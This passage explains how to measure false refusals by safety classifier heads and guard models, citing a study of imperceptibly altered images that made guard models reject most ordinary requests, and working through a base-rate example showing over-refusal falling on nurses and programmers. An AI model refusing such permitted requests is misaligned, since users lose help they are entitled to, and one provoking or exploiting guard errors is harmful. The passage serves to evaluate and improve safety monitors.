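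However, not every false alarm creates a new refusal, because the model may already decline the request. If a model refuses 10 of 100 harmless prompts and a head flags 23, including those 10, the head adds only 13 refusals. The fall in Vicuna's answer rate measures these added refusals directly, while a false positive rate can overstate them. A head's benefits also depend on what the model would do without it. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) argues that a monitor's verdict matters only when the protected model would have answered.

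Attackers can also try to provoke false refusals. In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) altered harmless images in ways people would not notice. Guard models then rejected 78% to 84% of ordinary requests containing those images.

Hard test sets, unlike easy ones, exaggerate how often an ordinary user will meet a false refusal. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues included OR-Bench in their harmless test data and warn that false positive rates on it should be much higher than in normal use. A developer needs both kinds of test and an estimate of how common harmless requests that sound alarming are.

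Suppose 1% of harmless requests sound alarming, and a head flags 23% of those but only 0.05% of the others. Out of a million harmless requests, it would flag 2,300 that sound alarming and 495 that don't. The overall rate is 0.28%, but 82% of the false alarms fall on 1% of the requests. The people who send those requests, who may include nurses asking about overdoses and programmers asking how to kill a process, would find the system far less useful than the overall rate implies.
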